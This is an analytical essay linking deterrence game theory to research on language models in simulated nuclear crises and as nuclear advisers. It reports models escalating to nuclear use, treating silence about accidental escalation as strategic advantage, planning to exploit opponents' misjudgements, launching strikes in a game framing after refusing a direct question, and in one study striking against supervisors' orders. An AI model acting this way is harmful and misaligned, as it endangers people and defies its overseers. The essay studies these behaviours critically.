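A simple model shows what restraint then requires. Suppose that peace is worth r per period to each side. If a first strike destroys the victim's power to retaliate, the attacker gets v in every period from then on. With probability s, that power survives and the victim strikes back. The attacker then suffers a one-off cost C and gets nothing afterwards. With δ again as the discount factor, restraint pays if

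r / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − s) × v / (1 − δ) − sC

The left side is the value of permanent peace. The right side is the expected value of attacking. Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives r ≥ (1 − s)v − s(1 − δ)C, and collecting the terms in s gives the lowest chance of surviving retaliation that will deter an attack:

s ≥ (v − r) / [v + (1 − δ)C]

With r = 1, v = 2.5 and C = 100, a successful attacker gets 2.5 times as much per period as it would in peace, and retaliation makes an attacker lose as much as 100 periods of peace are worth before discounting.

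| Discount factor | Value of permanent peace | Value of a successful strike | Cost of retaliation | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 43% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 58% |

Patience makes restraint harder in this game, whereas in the pricing market restraint became possible once the discount factor passed about 0.39 and got easier as it rose further. A more patient attacker puts more weight on what it will gain in later periods, while the loss from retaliation stays at 100. As δ approaches 1, the required chance approaches 60 percent for any fixed C, so threatening heavier retaliation helps less and less.

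### Patience as a cause of war

The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas made a similar argument in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000). In their model, two rivals would both be better off today if they divided what they are fighting over. But they cannot enforce an agreement to disarm, so peace means continuing to pay for weapons, whereas a victory would weaken the loser for years. The more they value the future, the more attractive war becomes, even though neither misunderstands the other. In a laboratory version of such a conflict, people also fought more often as the future became more important.

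*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) reaches a related result for first-strike advantages. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power in the opponent's favour. Nothing can hold the opponent to a promise not to exploit that shift. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 percent chance if its opponent does, and that war permanently destroys a tenth of what is at stake. By Powell's formula, no peaceful division can hold if the discount factor is 0.95, but this reason for war disappears at 0.8.

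Powell also points to the cost of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In the model above, if each side had to spend 0.3 per period on weapons, peace would be worth only 0.7. The chance of retaliation needed at δ = 0.95 would rise from 20 to 24 percent, assuming the winner of a war could stop spending.

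Patience makes war more attractive in the model only because retaliation costs the attacker once and victory pays it for ever. Suppose instead that retaliation costs the attacker c in every period, for instance by ruining its economy. Its total cost is then c / (1 − δ), and the condition becomes

r / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − s) × v / (1 − δ) − s × c / (1 − δ)

Every term now contains 1 / (1 − δ), so it cancels, leaving s ≥ (v − r) / (v + c). With a cost of c = 5 per period, which totals 100 at a discount factor of 0.95, the required chance is 20 percent whatever the discount factor. Powell makes the same distinction, noting that a one-off cost of war becomes negligible relative to all future benefits as δ approaches 1, but war remains costly if it destroys a share of those benefits.

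Nuclear retaliation would do lasting damage, so patience need not undermine nuclear deterrence. The one-off case better fits smaller attacks, such as a strike on a rival's satellites that provokes a single round of retaliation but gives the attacker a lasting advantage. A designer who makes a military system more far-sighted to make it more cautious could therefore make it more willing to launch such an attack.

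### The fear of being struck first

The condition for restraint compares attacking with permanent peace, as if each side could be sure that the other would hold back. But GPT-5 often attacked to avoid being the victim. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, analyse this motive in a game with the same structure, in which peace pays both sides every period until someone attacks. They write F for the total payoff of a surprise attack, W for a war in which both attack at once, and S for suffering a surprise attack. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as

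r / (1 − δ) ≥ F

The earlier condition is a special case of this one, with F equal to (1 − s)v / (1 − δ) − sC. Now suppose that each side has its own, very slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Neither can then be certain what the other will do, and between equally armed rivals peace lasts only if

r / (1 − δ) > F + (W − S)

The added term is what a side gains by attacking when the other attacks too. The term doesn't go away, however small the inaccuracy. The second condition tests whether a side would still hold back if it thought the other was as likely to attack as not.

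In the example, a surprise attack has a 30 percent chance of leaving the victim able to retaliate, so its value (F) is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, peace is worth 20, so a side that expects its opponent to hold back does better by holding back too. But if a simultaneous war (W) is worth −10 and suffering a surprise attack (S) is worth −30, then F + (W − S) is 5 + 20, or 25, which exceeds the value of peace. A side that thought its opponent equally likely to attack or hold back would then do better to attack, with an expected value of −2.5 compared with −5 for holding back.

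More weapons can therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence. They make war worse for the attacker, which lowers F, but may make it even worse for a side caught by surprise, which raises W − S. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that extremely destructive weapons deter, because both sides lose about equally whoever strikes first, while weapons of intermediate power can make war more likely. If one side is far stronger, striking first changes little for either, so peace may last where two equally strong sides would fight. But the weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter the stronger one.

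A third state might punish an aggressor or protect its victim, but Chupilkin's third agent could only attack or do nothing. According to Chassang and Padro i Miquel, an outsider's promise to stop a war after some delay weakens peace when temptation is the only danger, because it shortens the attacker's punishment. When the danger is fear, the same promise can strengthen peace by making a surprise attack less disastrous for the victim. An attacker may also not know who is watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, proves that an argument for striking first that assumes nothing about unobserved parties can fail if there is an even chance that one of them will act. The same applies to arguments for holding back, except when every alternative would mean certain destruction.

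### What takes the place of the next round

In a pricing market, a seller that is undercut always survives to punish its rival, so restraint depends on how much both sellers value future rounds. In the attack model, restraint depends on s, the probability that the ability to retaliate survives an attack. If it is certain to survive, a side never gains by attacking, even if it cares nothing about the future. If it is certain to be destroyed, restraint is worthwhile only when a successful attack would bring no more per period than peace does.

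Schelling's advice to protect weapons fits both conditions. Missiles on submarines, for example, make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, which lowers F. They also leave their owner better able to defend itself after an attack, which raises S and gives it less reason to strike first out of fear. A larger arsenal that an enemy could destroy on the ground has neither advantage.

Protected forces deter only if the opponent believes they would survive, and hiding them makes that harder to prove. An automated system that decides whether to attack would have to work from an estimate of s. Suppose the true value of s is 50 percent, the discount factor is 0.99 and the other numbers are as in the table. An attack is then worth 75 on average, and peace is worth 100. A system that estimated s at 40 percent would value the attack at 110 and launch it.

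Trial and error can't correct this mistake, because nobody can launch a first strike just to test whether the other side could still retaliate. A system trained on simulated wars would learn only the value of s that its designers had built into the simulation.

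## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave language models more room to respond to an attack than they had in Ricci's nuclear game. In simulated crises lasting up to 40 turns, each side could answer the other's last move with anything from surrender to nuclear war. The models seldom restrained each other. Most threats failed to make an opponent back down, and the model whose restraint was most predictable lost to opponents that exploited it.

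### Thirty steps from surrender to nuclear war

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has far more warheads, and the other has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

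In every turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next move. It then issues a public signal of what it intends to do and chooses an action, which doesn't have to match the signal. Both sides decide simultaneously, and neither sees the other's signal until the following turn. A signal can therefore build or damage a reputation, but it can't warn the opponent about the move it accompanies.

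The 30 actions form an escalation ladder, an idea from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Each action has a number, but the models see only the descriptions.

| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
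| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals and threats, including a test explosion |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Larger nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

Territory shifts towards the side with the higher number, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gets five points ahead wins at once. Any action at 125 or above carries a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushes it up by one to three steps. Only the side that has the accident knows that the escalation was unintended.

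At least one accident happened in 86 percent of games. A model could have explained publicly that the escalation was accidental, but Payne quotes output from several that described silence as an advantage. Gemini, for example, produced a plan to exploit its opponent's overestimate of its recklessness.

In 95 percent of the study's games (20 of 21), both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling. The paper also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, and *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) repeats that figure in a quotation from Payne. The tactical-use figure counts every action numbered 450 or higher, including the threats at 850 and 950. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so actual use may have been somewhat rarer. All-out nuclear war occurred three times.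 Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into an attack on cities.

### Threats and concessions

Opponents de-escalated in the next turn after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the rate was 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28) in the appendix. Opponents backed down at a similar rate, 27 percent (77 of 285), after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

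These figures measure compellence, Schelling's term for making an opponent retreat from something it is already doing, rather than deterrence, which keeps it from starting. Compellence is usually harder. A threat counts as failed here if the opponent stayed at the same level, although the opponent might have escalated further without it. The study also gives no comparable rate for opponents' responses to non-nuclear moves. The 25 percent figure shows that threats seldom forced a retreat, but some may still have prevented further escalation.

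No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

Credible threats didn't always prevent escalation either. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear levels in turn 4 and ended in turn 7. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game ran for all 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear signal. The two games used different scenarios, so credibility may have had little to do with either result.

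### Restraint that the other side exploited

GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether a game had a deadline. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Eleven of those 12 ended in an outright win, half of them well before the deadline.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
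|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Actions close to the signal, all games | 72% | 75% | 50% |

An average of 78 corresponds roughly to a full conventional assault, so GPT-5.2 was restrained only by comparison. In games without a deadline, it usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents learned that they could escalate further without much risk, and they gained territory each time they did.

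GPT-5.2 made threats, including 241 of the 285 conditional ones, but rarely carried them out. In one game it promised "appropriate measures" if its opponent, Claude, advanced further or used nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons that same turn, while GPT-5.2 announced only that it was considering using its own. In its private notes, Claude called this the decisive moment to break its opponent's resolve.

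The theory of tacit collusion predicts this outcome, because a rival has a reason to hold back only if the other side's restraint is conditional, and GPT-5.2's restraint was close to unconditional. In the pricing experiments, the simulated sellers usually went back to high prices after a price war, and both gained from doing so. In the nuclear game, however, retaliation seldom led the other side to retreat, and a side that did retreat didn't get its lost territory back.

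The longest period of mutual restraint in the tournament came when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself. This resembles the pricing programs that kept prices high with their training partners but not with new ones, although nothing suggests that the two copies had practised the game together. Even in this match, one side slowly lost territory and never fought hard to recover it.

When a game had a deadline, GPT-5.2 used the threat of defeat as a reason to escalate, much as Chupilkin's models attacked when they knew which period was the last. In a winner-take-all contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive based on GPT-5.2's long record of doing less than it had threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

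Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. In that turn, GPT-5.2 signalled the same nuclear strikes it chose, which doesn't look like planned deception. Gemini failed to predict the strikes because it couldn't see the signal in time and relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour instead. A government that judges a rival's system by how it behaved in earlier, less urgent crises could make the same mistake.

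These conclusions rest on very few games. GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline against other models, three of them against Claude. If its six wins had been randomly distributed among its 12 games against other models, all six would have been in deadline games about 3 percent of the time. So luck is an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the only cause. The deadline games also had different stories, including one in which the model was told its government would fall if it lost. Payne acknowledges this problem and also mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even when it was told that survival required striking first.

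He suggests that the restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. If raters prefer peaceful answers, a model may learn to avoid escalation in most situations without learning to rule it out. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether that happened.

### What the rules rewarded

The scoring explains many of these results. Payne compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but each side gains territory only at the other's expense, and threats can't sustain restraint in a purely zero-sum game. Both sides lose troops and weapons in combat, and mutual destruction is possible, but neither counts towards the territorial balance that decides who wins.

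The scenarios also describe backing down as a disaster. In one, allies will defect if the leader looks weak, and in another, the side that hesitates faces annihilation. Under the rules, a model that conceded would give up territory, and it would also be ignoring the warnings in its instructions. The lack of concessions is therefore less surprising than how differently the three models behaved under the same rules.

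A small test supports this explanation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models lead two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Both sides found ways out of the crisis, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. They also can't tell whether the first two versions escalated less than Payne's games because of the models' goals or because the models could choose their moves freely.

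*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has much less on ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn an overly aggressive version of how governments think. This may explain why the models escalate so readily in general, but not why GPT-5.2's average escalation level more than doubled in games with a deadline, since its training was the same in games without one.

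Panda and Reddie also object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. Wargames are useful because they show how people with real experience reason under pressure, while games between language models show only how language models behave. This limits what the results can show about presidents, but it matters less when the question is how opposing AI systems behave.

The models may also have been role-playing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but would launch one as a move in a board game. In that game, the model advises the only side with nuclear weapons. It makes a single decision in the last round, with instructions to win and no possibility of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when its side was already certain to win.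 Claude Opus 4.6, given the same English instructions, never launched unless its side was losing.

Claude Opus faced no threat of retaliation, so deterrence can't explain its restraint. Such restraint may also depend on details no opponent would know. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when its side was winning comfortably. The rate rose to 93 percent when an added instruction told it to write out all its reasoning in English, and fell to 37 percent when the instruction specified Japanese instead.

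Role-play only partly excuses the models' behaviour, because a military system's instructions would also give it a role, a goal and a description of the situation. The board-game result suggests that a model's refusal to discuss a real strike is weak evidence of what it would recommend if the same choice were presented in a different form.

Earlier language models also showed a tendency to escalate. In experiments by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, language models led invented nations that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 later models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear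 War*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage, and nuclear use was usually limited.

### The same question, asked five times

Most militaries would be more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The models recommended a course of action from a short list, and the researchers varied which real country was making the decision. They put every version of every question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

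In the 76 crisis scenarios, the options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers were to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up at most 2 percent of any model's answers.

That seems inconsistent with tactical nuclear use in almost every one of Payne's games, but part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. His games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 percent of its decisions, nearly half of such games would include it. Payne's appendix lists only 28 actions at 450 or above that left the opponent a turn to respond, about 4 percent of all moves. A small chance of extreme advice may be tolerable in a single consultation but not over dozens in a long crisis.

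Asking the same question again often changed the answer. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of crisis prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. The researchers shuffled the options each time, but this explains little of the disagreement, since the models only slightly favoured certain positions in the list. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the advice was typical.

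The choice of country affected the answers more than the wording of the crisis did. With North Korea as the decision-maker, 31 percent of answers were nuclear, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Sentences that called the crisis a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and by 4 for GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But advice that reflects a country's reputation for such threats could make that reputation self-fulfilling.

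The benchmark has no opponent, no consequences and no human answers for comparison. Its results suggest that fixed menus may hide some of the reciprocity that tacit restraint requires. In scenarios about arms-control agreements, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of the eight models refused about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions and let models reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Payne's ladder had no option for conditional cooperation, although a model could attach conditions to its signals.

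OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these experiments, so the exact rates are out of date. Only testing would show whether the newer models are calmer or more aggressive.

### Who has to be afraid

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne notes that militaries already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and that nobody proposes letting language models decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A model can still influence that decision through the information it gives the people who make it.

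In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the report, which described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, circulated across the US military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, adds that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it. The model had no authority to act, and people supervised its use.

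One argument for treating deterrence as political is that governments have something to lose. A government can fear for its cities, its army and its hold on power, while a model has only the goals that people give it. The government chooses those goals, decides whether to follow the model's advice and can withdraw a system that causes trouble. On this view, China deters the United States rather than its software, even if the software writes the reports.

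Retaliation could also work by leading people to replace the system being punished, which the pricing tests didn't include. The frozen programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested couldn't learn from punishment, but an owner who saw the losses could replace them. A government could likewise replace a military system that kept provoking damaging retaliation. That might take weeks, which is soon enough to stop a series of small intrusions but far too late to prevent a disarming first strike.

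However, a government can be rational about threats and still act on bad information. The officials who considered intercepting the Chinese ship could weigh how China might respond, but only against a nuclear shipment that didn't exist. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can worsen leaders' own blind spots, speed up escalation and flood them with information in a crisis. The government is still the one being deterred in that case, but a threat may influence it less than the information it receives.

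Automation could also make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne cites survey experiments by the same researchers suggesting that people may take a machine's threat more seriously because a leader may shrink from ordering retaliation, while a machine programmed to retaliate will not. In Abreu's model, firms had to want to punish, a requirement that an automated response removes. Automation also removes the chance for someone to notice that the attack was a false alarm, which is one reason for governments to keep people in control even if this makes their threats less certain.

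*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that others can audit. For deterrence, the safety case would need to show whether a model's advice changes with the wording, the language, the country or a deadline, as well as whether it is sensible on average. If the advice does change, a rival that can't see those details can't predict how the government will respond to a threat.

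Who is being deterred also depends on how much time officials have. A rival's threat can influence them during the crisis if they can check a report and reject a recommendation. But when a system has authority to respond within seconds, officials' fear of retaliation can affect only the instructions they gave it beforehand.
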